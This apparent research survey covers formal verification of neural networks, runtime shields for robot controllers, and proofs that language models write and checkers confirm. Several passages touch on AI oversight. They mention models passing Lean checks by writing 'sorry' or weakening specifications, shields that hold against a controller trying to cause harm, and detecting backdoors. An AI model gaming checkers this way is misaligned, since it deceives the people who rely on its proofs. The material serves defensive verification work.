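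| Images | Circuits from sampling that matched throughout the region | Average parts, sampling | Average parts, proof | Average time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampling method took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed to match the network somewhere in the region. The other method required a proof at each step of its search, so every circuit it produced matched the network throughout the region. These circuits were only slightly larger.

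Gao and colleagues froze the parts left out of the circuit at their average values. Another experiment used the verifier to cover all the values those parts take as the input varies over a region. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found using average values passed this stricter test.

Even a circuit from which no single part can be removed may be larger than necessary. Suppose a network's output equals its input b, and a circuit computes b XOR a XOR a. Removing one copy of a gives the wrong answer, but removing both gives the right one. The search avoids such cases if adding parts to a circuit that matches the network never breaks the match, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives conditions under which this holds.

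These guarantees are limited by the verifier that produces them, so they cover only small regions and small networks. They also show only that the circuit agrees with the network. If the network misreads a traffic sign, a matching circuit will misread it too, though its smaller size may make the mistake easier to trace.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge to interpretability researchers. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

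ARC judges an explanation of a network by how well it can be used to estimate the network's accuracy from the weights, without test runs. This calculation is easy for a network with 10 parameters that reads a pair of numbers. The difference between the network's two output scores is a linear function of those numbers in each of six regions. In two of the regions, the function's two coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, which implies about one error per 13,000 input pairs, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

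The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. It does not yet understand a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what five of this network's 16 hidden units do. For example, one approximately stores the largest number before the latest input, and others store the largest number with a particular recent one left out. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have dense connections, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the units become more complex.

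Readers who attempted the challenge online have described more of the network's behaviour, but nobody appears to have used a description to produce a good estimate. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match the accuracy of random testing with the same amount of computation.

Researchers failed to explain a network with 432 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled every competition instance for VGG-16, which has 138 million. Those instances only concerned what happens near particular images, so settling them did not require explaining how VGG-16 recognises anything. ARC wants to explain why a network succeeds across all its inputs. Its difficulties are therefore poor evidence about whether narrow specifications can be verified, but they bear directly on Yudkowsky's question of how to get from arithmetic to a statement about what a system is doing. They also make it doubtful that anyone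 will soon extract all the knowledge of a language model.

### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes from the compact-proof results that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof must rule out every harmful way a network's parts could interact, including ones unrelated to why the network works. This often means proving that some pattern is absent, which mathematicians find very hard even in simple cases. For example, they have not proved that each digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, though they have found no reason to doubt it.

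ARC proposes to replace proofs with heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate, assuming there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. For π, it estimates that one digit in ten is a zero. For the 10,000 small errors, it would treat the signs as random and estimate a total of about 0.1 instead of allowing for 10. When ARC applied this approach to the networks of Gross and colleagues, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

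ARC grades an explanation by adding the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known, both measured in bits. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all come up heads, or 256 bits.

Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs one bit. An OR gate gives "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so the total falls to

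1 + 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 107 bits

The two halves of the circuit feeding the last gate always give opposite outputs, so one of them is always true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. The best explanation here is also a proof, but ARC does not expect that in general. For a circuit that scrambles data as a cryptographic hash function does, the best available explanation would probably treat the output as random.

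Giving up proof would mean losing what attracted Omohundro to it. A small trusted program can check a proof, but it cannot check whether a heuristic estimate has overlooked a pattern. A valid proof also stays valid, whereas a heuristic estimate may change when someone notices something new. This might be acceptable for most engineering, since engineers already rely on tests, which have the same weakness.

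The loss is more serious if someone has hidden a pattern on purpose, or if the system itself might work against its designers, because it is then wrong to assume by default that unknown patterns are absent. ARC proposes to build the explanation during training, so that it accounts for whatever training put into the network, including any backdoor. ARC also hopes to use heuristic explanations to detect when a network reaches a familiar output by an unfamiliar mechanism. Both are research plans, and neither has yet worked on a large network.

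Some evidence suggests that such estimates can beat testing. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies plain feed-forward networks with many units per layer and random weights. Its method calculates how each layer changes the statistical distribution of the inputs, and it is more accurate than running the network on random samples for a given number of arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time is less clear, because some minor operations take up most of the time. The paper conjectures that a method of this kind can match any estimation procedure if it also has access to the network's training history.

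Random weights are the easiest case for this approach because the assumption that no pattern exists is true by construction. Training puts patterns into the weights, and finding enough of them can be hard, as it was for the 432-parameter network.

### Whether short proofs exist

The bounds may be weak because short proofs of strong bounds are hard for people to find, or because no such proofs exist. In 2021 Omohundro expected language models to become powerful theorem provers, which would help only if the proofs exist. ARC is pessimistic because they may not.

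No one appears to have published a test of whether a language-model prover, given a network's trained weights, can prove something about the network's behaviour as a whole. The tools are available, since TorchLean can be used to state theorems about a network in a form that Lean can check. The networks of Gross and colleagues would make good subjects because checking every sequence gives their true accuracy.

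If a prover could guarantee 99 per cent accuracy for one of these networks in about two million operations, that would show that people had missed a short proof. Failure would be harder to interpret, because it might only mean that the prover was not good enough. Experimenters could allow for this by also testing the prover on hand-built networks whose design is known, such as ARC's network with 22 hidden units. If it repeatedly succeeded on these and failed on trained networks of similar size and accuracy, that would be evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the trained networks have no short proofs.

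## Verified controllers and runtime checks in working systems

Engineers who need a guarantee for one machine can give its network a narrow job, define what the network must never do in terms of a few measurements, and check only that it never does those things. This often lets them avoid the question of whether the network has a short explanation. The best-known attempt involved a set of networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft.

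### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing to succeed the one on today's airliners. Its designers calculated in advance the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds and stored it in a table. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, the table takes more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Together the networks take less than 3 megabytes.

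Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to run based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

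Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten properties of these networks. One states that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network will not output "clear of conflict". With the distance ρ in feet, the angles θ and ψ in radians and the speeds v in feet per second, the formula is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

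The tool proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours in total. Proving a property about distant, slow intruders took 110 hours for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. Another property failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable. They also found an input on which one network contradicted the table, and planned to retrain that network. Their tool used floating-point arithmetic, so they did not claim strict soundness.

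The head-on property is weaker than it sounds. Two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. The proof rules out an absurd output in a situation where no advice could prevent the collision.

Proving that aircraft stay apart requires a model of how they move and an analysis of the whole sequence of advice. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no such proof existed for the 45 networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then tried to find one under the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

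"Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe" (Bak and Tran, 2022) tests neural networks that issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions. The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, so that each network has only finitely many inputs to check. It then works backwards one second at a time from every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude. If no chain of steps leads back to a normal starting position, the rounded system is safe. The search found such chains within a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, produced the same near-collisions. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into danger.

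Random testing would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 0.07 near-collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters at changing altitude. They proved the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks failed again. Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters through the lookup table, so their results do not show how many of the failures come from the networks. Some may occur because a slow aircraft cannot escape a fast one, whatever advice it gets.

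Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had more success with simplified systems they built for research. They proved that their networks for horizontal and vertical avoidance kept the aircraft apart in their model.

The 45 ACAS Xu networks seem never to have been the working system. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reported that the FAA was exploring them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, still treat network versions as research and the table as the reference. ACAS Xu is therefore good evidence about verification tools, which can now prove or disprove the original properties in minutes, but it isn't an example of a verified network in service.

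### Certificates that cover every trajectory

Bak and Tran had to trace flights step by step. A certificate avoids this. It is an additional function of the system's state, chosen so that checking one step from every state covers trajectories of any length.

Suppose a drone flies along a corridor, and x is its distance in metres from the centre line, negative on the left. Without control, the distance grows by 20 per cent every second. A network with two ReLU units computes the correction

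u = −0.8 ReLU(x) + 0.6 ReLU(−x)

and one second later the drone is at 1.2x + u. This equals 0.4x on the right of the line and 0.6x on the left.

A stability certificate, also called a Lyapunov function, is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Here V(x) = |x| works, because it shrinks by at least 40 per cent each second. A drone that starts 10 metres to the left will be 6 metres away after one second, then 3.6, then 2.16. Distance to the target is not always a suitable certificate. A pendulum repeatedly swings past its resting point and away from it before stopping, but friction reduces its total energy, so energy can serve as V.

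A barrier certificate shows that a system never enters a forbidden region, even if the system never settles down. Suppose gusts push the drone by up to 2 metres each second and the walls are 6 metres from the centre line. The function B(x) = |x| − 5 is zero or negative whenever the drone is within 5 metres of the line. From anywhere in that range, the network brings the drone within 3 metres of the line, and a gust can then push it no farther than 5, so B never becomes positive and a drone that starts in that range never hits a wall.

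The guarantee depends on the assumption about the wind. With the same network but gusts of up to 2.5 metres, a drone 5 metres to the left can be at 5.5 metres after one gust, 5.8 after two and 5.98 after three, and a fourth gust in a row pushes it into the wall.

For harder systems, researchers usually train the certificate as another small network. They join it to the controller and a model of the physics, and a verifier searches for a state in which the certificate's condition fails. They can add any such state to the training data and try again. In the 2025 verification competition, α,β-CROWN settled every instance of this kind, half of them with proofs. Training for verifiability has succeeded here, but only on machines whose motion a few equations describe well.

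### Shields for controllers that nobody can verify

A certificate of this kind still requires a controller small enough for a verifier to analyze. A runtime shield removes that requirement. This simple program sits between the controller and the motors, checks each proposed action, and replaces any that could take the system out of a safe region.

In the corridor, the controller could be a language model of any size. The shield accepts a proposed correction u only if 1.2x + u is within 3 metres of the centre line, which leaves room for a 2-metre gust. Otherwise it uses the correction from the two-unit network. That correction always passes this check when the drone is within 5 metres of the line, so the shield always has a safe action. The proof covers the shield and the two-unit network, and it holds whatever the language model proposes.

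A shield has to check far enough ahead to keep a safe action available. If a car's shield checked only whether the next step would hit a wall, it could let the car come within a metre of the wall at full speed, too late for braking to prevent a crash. Designing a good shield is therefore much the same work as finding a barrier certificate.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes other drawbacks of shields. Finding a safe replacement action at every step can be too slow for a robot that must act many times a second, and the replacement may be a poor choice for the task. Developers also cannot tell from the shield alone how often it will have to intervene. The paper's design, FEARL, is meant to let them find this out before deployment.

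### FEARL

FEARL divides a robot's controller into two parts. A large model reads the camera image and the instruction and summarises them as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes this list and readings from safety sensors, such as laser distances, and chooses the action. Developers verify only the small network, and they require each safety rule to hold for every possible list from the large model, so a hallucination in the large model cannot invalidate the proof.

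The verifier certifies a region of the small network's inputs where the network follows the rules by itself, and the shield operates only outside that region. Corsi and colleagues tried this on three simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a target named in its instructions. For the indoor task, they used two large models, including SmolVLA, a ready-made model that turns images and language into robot actions.

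| Task | Safety sensors | Certified share of inputs | Verification time | Violations, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Position | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 11 laser distances | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 laser distances | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
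| Outdoor | Position and heading | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, there were no violations in any task. The shield usually lowered the success rate by about two percentage points, but the drop was twelve points with SmolVLA, even though the SmolVLA version had the larger certified region of the two indoor versions. The size of the certified region is evidently a poor guide to how much a shield will interfere, because it doesn't reflect where the robot spends its time.

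Corsi and colleagues also put a version of the indoor controller on a real wheeled robot without retraining it. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, and it collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without it. It reached its target in 61.1 per cent of runs either way. Eighteen runs are too few to establish a low collision rate, since a robot that collided in 15 per cent of runs would have about a one in 20 chance of completing all 18 without a collision.

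The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary proof because the verifier relies on sampling. It establishes with 99.99 per cent confidence that the controller breaks a rule in at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region. For the custom indoor model, this would allow about two forbidden actions in a run of 500 steps if the robot encountered all inputs equally often, and more if it spent longer in the parts of the region where the controller breaks rules. The evidence that no violations occur therefore comes mainly from testing.

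For these tasks, an always-on shield would be simpler and give more certainty, because it would catch every forbidden action without needing a verified network. The indoor rules only compare laser distances with a threshold of 0.2 metres, which a processor can do at every step. FEARL's method would be more useful where checking an action takes a lot of computation.

The rules also leave gaps. The indoor robot can turn left, turn right or go forward, but it cannot stop. If obstacles are within 0.2 metres on both sides, the rules forbid all three actions. The outdoor rules resemble Omohundro's example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. Within 2 metres of the boundary, the robot may not walk forward if it faces within 45 degrees of straight out. A robot at the boundary that faces 60 degrees from straight out can therefore obey every rule and still walk over the line. A proof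 that the network follows the rules would not reveal this gap, but a barrier certificate would, because it has to account for where each step leads.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation has stricter rules about evidence than robotics research, so its rules are a useful guide to the standard that a learned component must meet. The most detailed European document is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2024. Level 1 covers systems that assist people, and Level 2 covers systems that work with them as a team.

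According to Christensen and colleagues, the guidance extends the usual development process with steps for training the model and checking it afterward. Applicants must define the system's operating conditions and check the model against written requirements. They must also bound how much worse it may perform on new data and show that it behaves stably throughout those conditions, including in rare cases. Testing alone cannot show this, and formal proof is one way to supply part of the evidence.

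In a 2026 discussion paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA describes a similarly broad mixture of assurance methods, which includes requirements, robustness tests, monitoring of performance in service, and controls on how developers collect and label data. These methods are meant to show that the system works safely "within its declared operational domain". The agency does not ask anyone to explain the weights or give up neural networks.

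Much of this is still provisional. EASA set out detailed specifications in its proposal NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation and plans for another proposal in 2026 that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. By August 2026, EASA was also consulting on a new issue of its guidance that covers AI in general rather than only machine learning. Christensen and colleagues describe AS6983, a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, as forthcoming. They say researchers have fitted learned components, such as a runway-sign classifier, into conventional assurance processes only up to level C, two levels below the most critical.

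Their own proposal for the more critical levels, again applied to collision avoidance, is a "safety net" that combines a network with a table of corrections. Developers run the network on every point of a grid, compare the results with the original table and store the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In use, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction if there is one. Otherwise, it runs the network. The system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, however badly the network was trained.

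For a simplified horizontal system, the networks were right on 99.65 per cent of points, and the whole safety net takes up 4.76 megabytes, compared with 223 megabytes for a simplified vertical system. Christensen and colleagues argue that such a system meets several of EASA's objectives by construction, but this is their reading of the guidance, not an approval from the agency.

They compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes that the full ACAS X needs, but their simplified systems cover far fewer situations. The horizontal system has about 2.2 million grid points, so an ordinary table with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 megabytes, less than half the size of the safety net, and give exactly the same advice. The vertical system has 36 million points, so its table would take about 35 megabytes. The networks therefore save no memory in this demonstration. They might at full scale,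 where the grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the horizontal system and about 130 million for each part of the vertical one.

### How much this counts against the claim

Every network in these examples is a standard kind trained by gradient descent, and some of the proofs concern safety directly. Developers do not need a new paradigm to verify a component that has a handful of inputs, a good model of its surroundings and a mathematical definition of the danger. Yudkowsky's claim would therefore be false if it covered every AI component. But none of the collision-avoidance networks is known to be in service, and neither the competition's certificates nor FEARL's tests involve a commercial product. The examples are stronger evidence that verified controllers are possible than that developers will accept the burden of verification.

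These systems also succeed because they rely little on the hard parts of learning. The collision-avoidance networks learned to reproduce a table that people had already calculated, so the correct answers were known before training. In FEARL, the large model handles tasks that no one could program by hand, such as working out which target an instruction refers to, and the proof deliberately excludes them. If the large model picks the wrong target, the robot will avoid the walls but still go to the wrong place.

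A shield can be sound even against a controller that is trying to cause harm, which most tests cannot guarantee. For some dangers, this removes the need to answer Yudkowsky's question about how to get from arithmetic to a statement about what a mind is trying to do. A shield works if sensors can measure the danger and a safe action is always available. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table. A laser scanner cannot recognise a glass, so the rule would depend on the large model's own perception, which nobody has verified.

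## Software written and proved correct by language models

A shield is an ordinary program, so someone has to write it and prove that it works. Experts once needed years to write and verify a few thousand lines of code. Language models now do much of this writing and proving, and engineers can use the results without understanding or trusting the models.

### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

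The arrangement dates from the 1990s, when the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code so that an operating system could safely run programs from strangers. The stranger sends a proof along with the program, and the operating system runs the program only if a small checker accepts the proof. It does not matter who the stranger is or how he found the proof.

People supply a specification, a language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a checker accepts or rejects them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best applications for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof they hallucinate and they have to try again. According to Tegmark, such a checker is 300 lines of Python. If the checker is sound, any theorem whose proof it accepts is true even if the model was trying to deceive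 its users, so nobody has to prove anything about the model's weights.

The task that Gross and colleagues gave their small transformers, finding the largest number in a list, makes a short example. For a list a[0], …, a[n−1] with at least one entry, the specification puts two conditions on the result m:

- m is at least as large as every entry
- m equals one of the entries

Without the second condition, a program could add up the entries, ignoring minus signs, and still pass. A model might write this code:

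```
m = a[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m = a[i]
    i = i + 1
return m
```

The list can have any length, so running the program on every possible list is impossible. The proof relies on the loop invariant that i lies between 1 and n, and m is the largest of the first i entries.

The checker first confirms that the invariant, that m is the largest of the first i entries, holds at the start, when i is 1 and m is a[0]. It then confirms that each pass of the loop preserves the invariant. If a[i] is greater than m, the program sets m to a[i]. Otherwise m is already at least a[i] and stays the same. In both cases m is now the largest of the first i + 1 entries, so the invariant holds again once i goes up by 1. Because i grows with every pass, it eventually reaches n and the loop ends. At that point m is the largest of all n entries, as the specification requires.

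If the model had written `i < n - 1`, the proof would fail at the last step, because the loop would stop one entry early. A test would still pass on any list whose largest number appears before the last entry.

Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues point out in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* that a checker can confirm an invariant of this kind without examining the whole program. Finding one is undecidable in general, but a language model can guess, and a wrong guess does no harm because the checker will reject it.

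The short proofs about trained transformers covered only lists of four small numbers and allowed for some wrong answers. The one-paragraph proof above guarantees the right answer for a list of any length, with whole numbers of any size.

### Ways around the checker

A model can pass Lean's checks without proving its code correct, either by weakening the specification or by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept a claim without proof and print only a warning. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that write Lean proofs. The coding agent can edit only marked parts of a file, so the specification and the theorem stay fixed. The system's rules also bar `sorry` and an instruction that makes the program run different code from the code the proof describes.

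Anthropic took similar precautions with a much longer proof, that of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents wrote the proof in Lean in just under two weeks. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that it proves the same statement that appears in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

The checker may also contain a mistake. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its kernel, the small part that checks proofs, in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. People now rely on the checker even for proofs too long for anyone to read. According to the article, an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean in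 November 2026, and the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" the next day.

A verified program also depends on software that the proof doesn't cover. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with generated inputs. The proofs for such a library can include a theorem that decompressing compressed data returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code but exposed two bugs outside the boundary of the proofs. One was a buffer overflow, which writes data past the end of its allotted memory, in the runtime that Lean programs need to run.

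### Scores on benchmarks

Tegmark calls the task of writing both code and proof from a formal specification "vericoding". *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which he published with collaborators, measures how well language models do it. He reports that they succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Success on the easier task of proving that human-written code meets its specification rose, he says, from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

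Much of the difference between the languages probably comes from how much help each one gives. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that Dafny passes much of the verification to an automatic solver and leaves the user to supply hints, such as loop invariants, when the solver gets stuck. A Lean proof usually has to give more of the steps. Dafny has the highest score, but its guarantee is weaker than Lean's because users have to trust a large solver rather than a small kernel.

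Nobody appears to have published newer scores on the same benchmark. The closest are on Verina, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes as a test of writing code, specifications and proofs in Lean. In *Aleph Prover*, Logical Intelligence claims 100 per cent on Verina for its own system and 96.8 per cent for Aristotle, a rival. On another set of 100 tasks, taken from real software, it claims 94 per cent, against 65 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. These are a vendor's figures on different tasks, so the difference between 27 and 100 per cent does not measure progress since 2025, but they do suggest that the low score in Lean was temporary.

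### Proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). OSS-Fuzz runs many open-source libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs and reports any crash, a method called fuzz testing. The proofs total 180 million lines, an average of nearly 1.5 million per library.

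Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, two of the project's researchers, previously led the work on compact proofs about transformers. The new project shows that ordinary code, even when compiled into machine instructions, is much easier to verify than a transformer.

РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, so a test that had tried many inputs became a theorem about every input that met the stated conditions. Claude then proved that, under those conditions, calls to the libraries through 239 entry points would not cause failures. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the results.

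The attempt also exposed hundreds of hidden errors, according to the same report. Triggering one of them, in an image decoder, required about 64 megabytes of data and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzz tests would rarely try such an input. Another error let a counter fall below zero, which could make a decompression program write outside its memory. The attempt also exposed a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude repaired errors it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

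Proving that a library never crashes is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it does not show that the library's output is correct. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would meet the same specification. Anthropic itself warned that verified software is not free of bugs and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof.

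The theorems also cover single-threaded programs running on RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, in a mathematical model of Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes a caveat from Anthropic and Theorem that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library.

The common version is far more complicated. According to Leip, the routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the simple version, compiled for RISC-V. The optimised x86 version that his team had to handle has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The team still proved a security property for a run of an x86 program from launch to exit. The project began in mid-September 2026, and the team published its first result at the end of October.

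That theorem also has conditions. It assumes a particular model of the processor and no outside interference with the program, and it allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins. Leip argues that people should focus on theorem statements like this one and on the processor model. They can reuse the model for other programs, and the statements are much shorter than the proofs.

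### Signal's cryptography

Google DeepMind chose a stronger specification for a single target, Signal's protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (November 2026) announced that agents in a system called AlphaProof Code had verified the protocol's core protections down to machine instructions.

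According to Libnanews' *Signal*, one group of the theorems covers PQXDH, the procedure two people use to set up a shared secret even when one is offline. Another covers the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation so that someone who steals a key learns as little as possible about earlier and later messages. The proved properties include confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain key thefts.

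According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents based on Google's Gemini then wrote the proofs. Other agents audited the result and selected about one per cent of the code for people to examine, while Lean checked the rest. The process took four weeks.

The proof is over three million lines long according to the summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement, but more than six million according to press accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides the larger count into 1.2 million lines of reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million that connect it to the individual instructions of the compiled program.

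The amount people must take on trust matters more. Libnanews reports about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. A team can review that much, though it is three times the length of the seL4 operating-system core.

DeepMind also tested whether the method could distinguish secure code from insecure code. The researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence than failing to prove the code secure, which might only have meant that the agents were not capable enough to find a proof.

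The theorems take the low-level cryptographic operations as given. They apply to Signal's core library compiled for one kind of processor under Linux, but not to the app around it. Tom's Hardware notes that the theorems would probably not reveal a malicious app that copied messages before encrypting them. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified.

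Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs for the core of one new part of Signal's code, which alert engineers whenever a change breaks an expected property. UA.News reports that earlier work of this kind made DeepMind's analysis faster. Tegmark's Signal project continues separately, and Lean FRO (2026) describes it as a joint effort with Signal to verify both the protocol and its Rust source code.

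### How much faster this is

Software written and proved correct by language models is usually compared with seL4, which took 20 person-years, and CompCert, a C compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first big successes in verifying realistic software. CompCert's proof took six years, according to Tom's Hardware, and is eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny.

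The drop from six years to four weeks, a factor of nearly eighty, is only a loose measure of the speed-up. Four weeks is calendar time, and DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost. The older teams also had to invent many of the methods and libraries that later teams could use. The specifications differ in kind too, since CompCert's theorem is about a compiler and DeepMind's are about secrecy.

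Estimates of how much effort AI saves vary widely, even among people who know both ways of working. Lean FRO describes an AI-assisted proof about a component of the programming language Move that took 27 working days, and estimates that it would have taken five to six months without AI, four or five times as long. Theorem reports translating 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean with about two person-days of human effort instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years, a 350-fold reduction. Translating a textbook is a much more uniform task than the Move proof, and in both cases the longer time is a guess, because nobody did the work that way.

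Human effort has shifted towards guiding the models and writing specifications. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an engineer as "project manager". The DeepMind team put most of its effort into specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also see specification as the new bottleneck.

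The method is now used on production software as well as in demonstrations. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes using Lean and AI agents to verify new code for the company's production cryptography library. The engineers translate a published standard into a formal specification and the Rust code into a mathematical model, then prove that the two agree.

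### Which learned skills could become programs

Omohundro was right in 2021 that language models would become powerful theorem provers. Making proofs easy to produce did not require a new paradigm, since these models are ordinary large networks. The model that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean was a general-purpose one, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Cade Metz describes in the New York Times how models learn to write better Lean by trial and error, which is standard reinforcement learning.

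The verified software consists of image decoders, compression libraries and a messaging protocol. It contains no learned parts, so these programs are not AI components. They are evidence against Yudkowsky's claim only to the extent that programs can take over jobs that learned models do now, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted.

For some jobs, writing a verified program instead of training a network looks straightforward. The ACAS Xu networks approximate a table, and a short verified program could look up the table on any computer with enough memory. Ordinary code is a more sensible way to add binary numbers than the network Michaud and colleagues trained to do it. Verified programs could also do the work of many controllers, schedulers and route planners, because people can define a good answer mathematically and already know algorithms that find one.

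Chess is an intermediate case. Programs with hand-written rules for judging positions beat the best human players years before neural networks replaced those rules. A developer who wanted verifiable code could therefore build a superhuman chess program, though not the strongest one available. A proof could show that the program never makes an illegal move and always finds a forced win within a given number of moves, but not that it judges unclear positions well.

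For vision and open-ended language, nobody knows of a program that comes close. A language model writes code much faster than the researchers who built vision and translation systems by hand, but it would still have to discover an algorithm they did not find. MIPS often failed to extract programs from networks even for tasks far simpler than recognising a glass.

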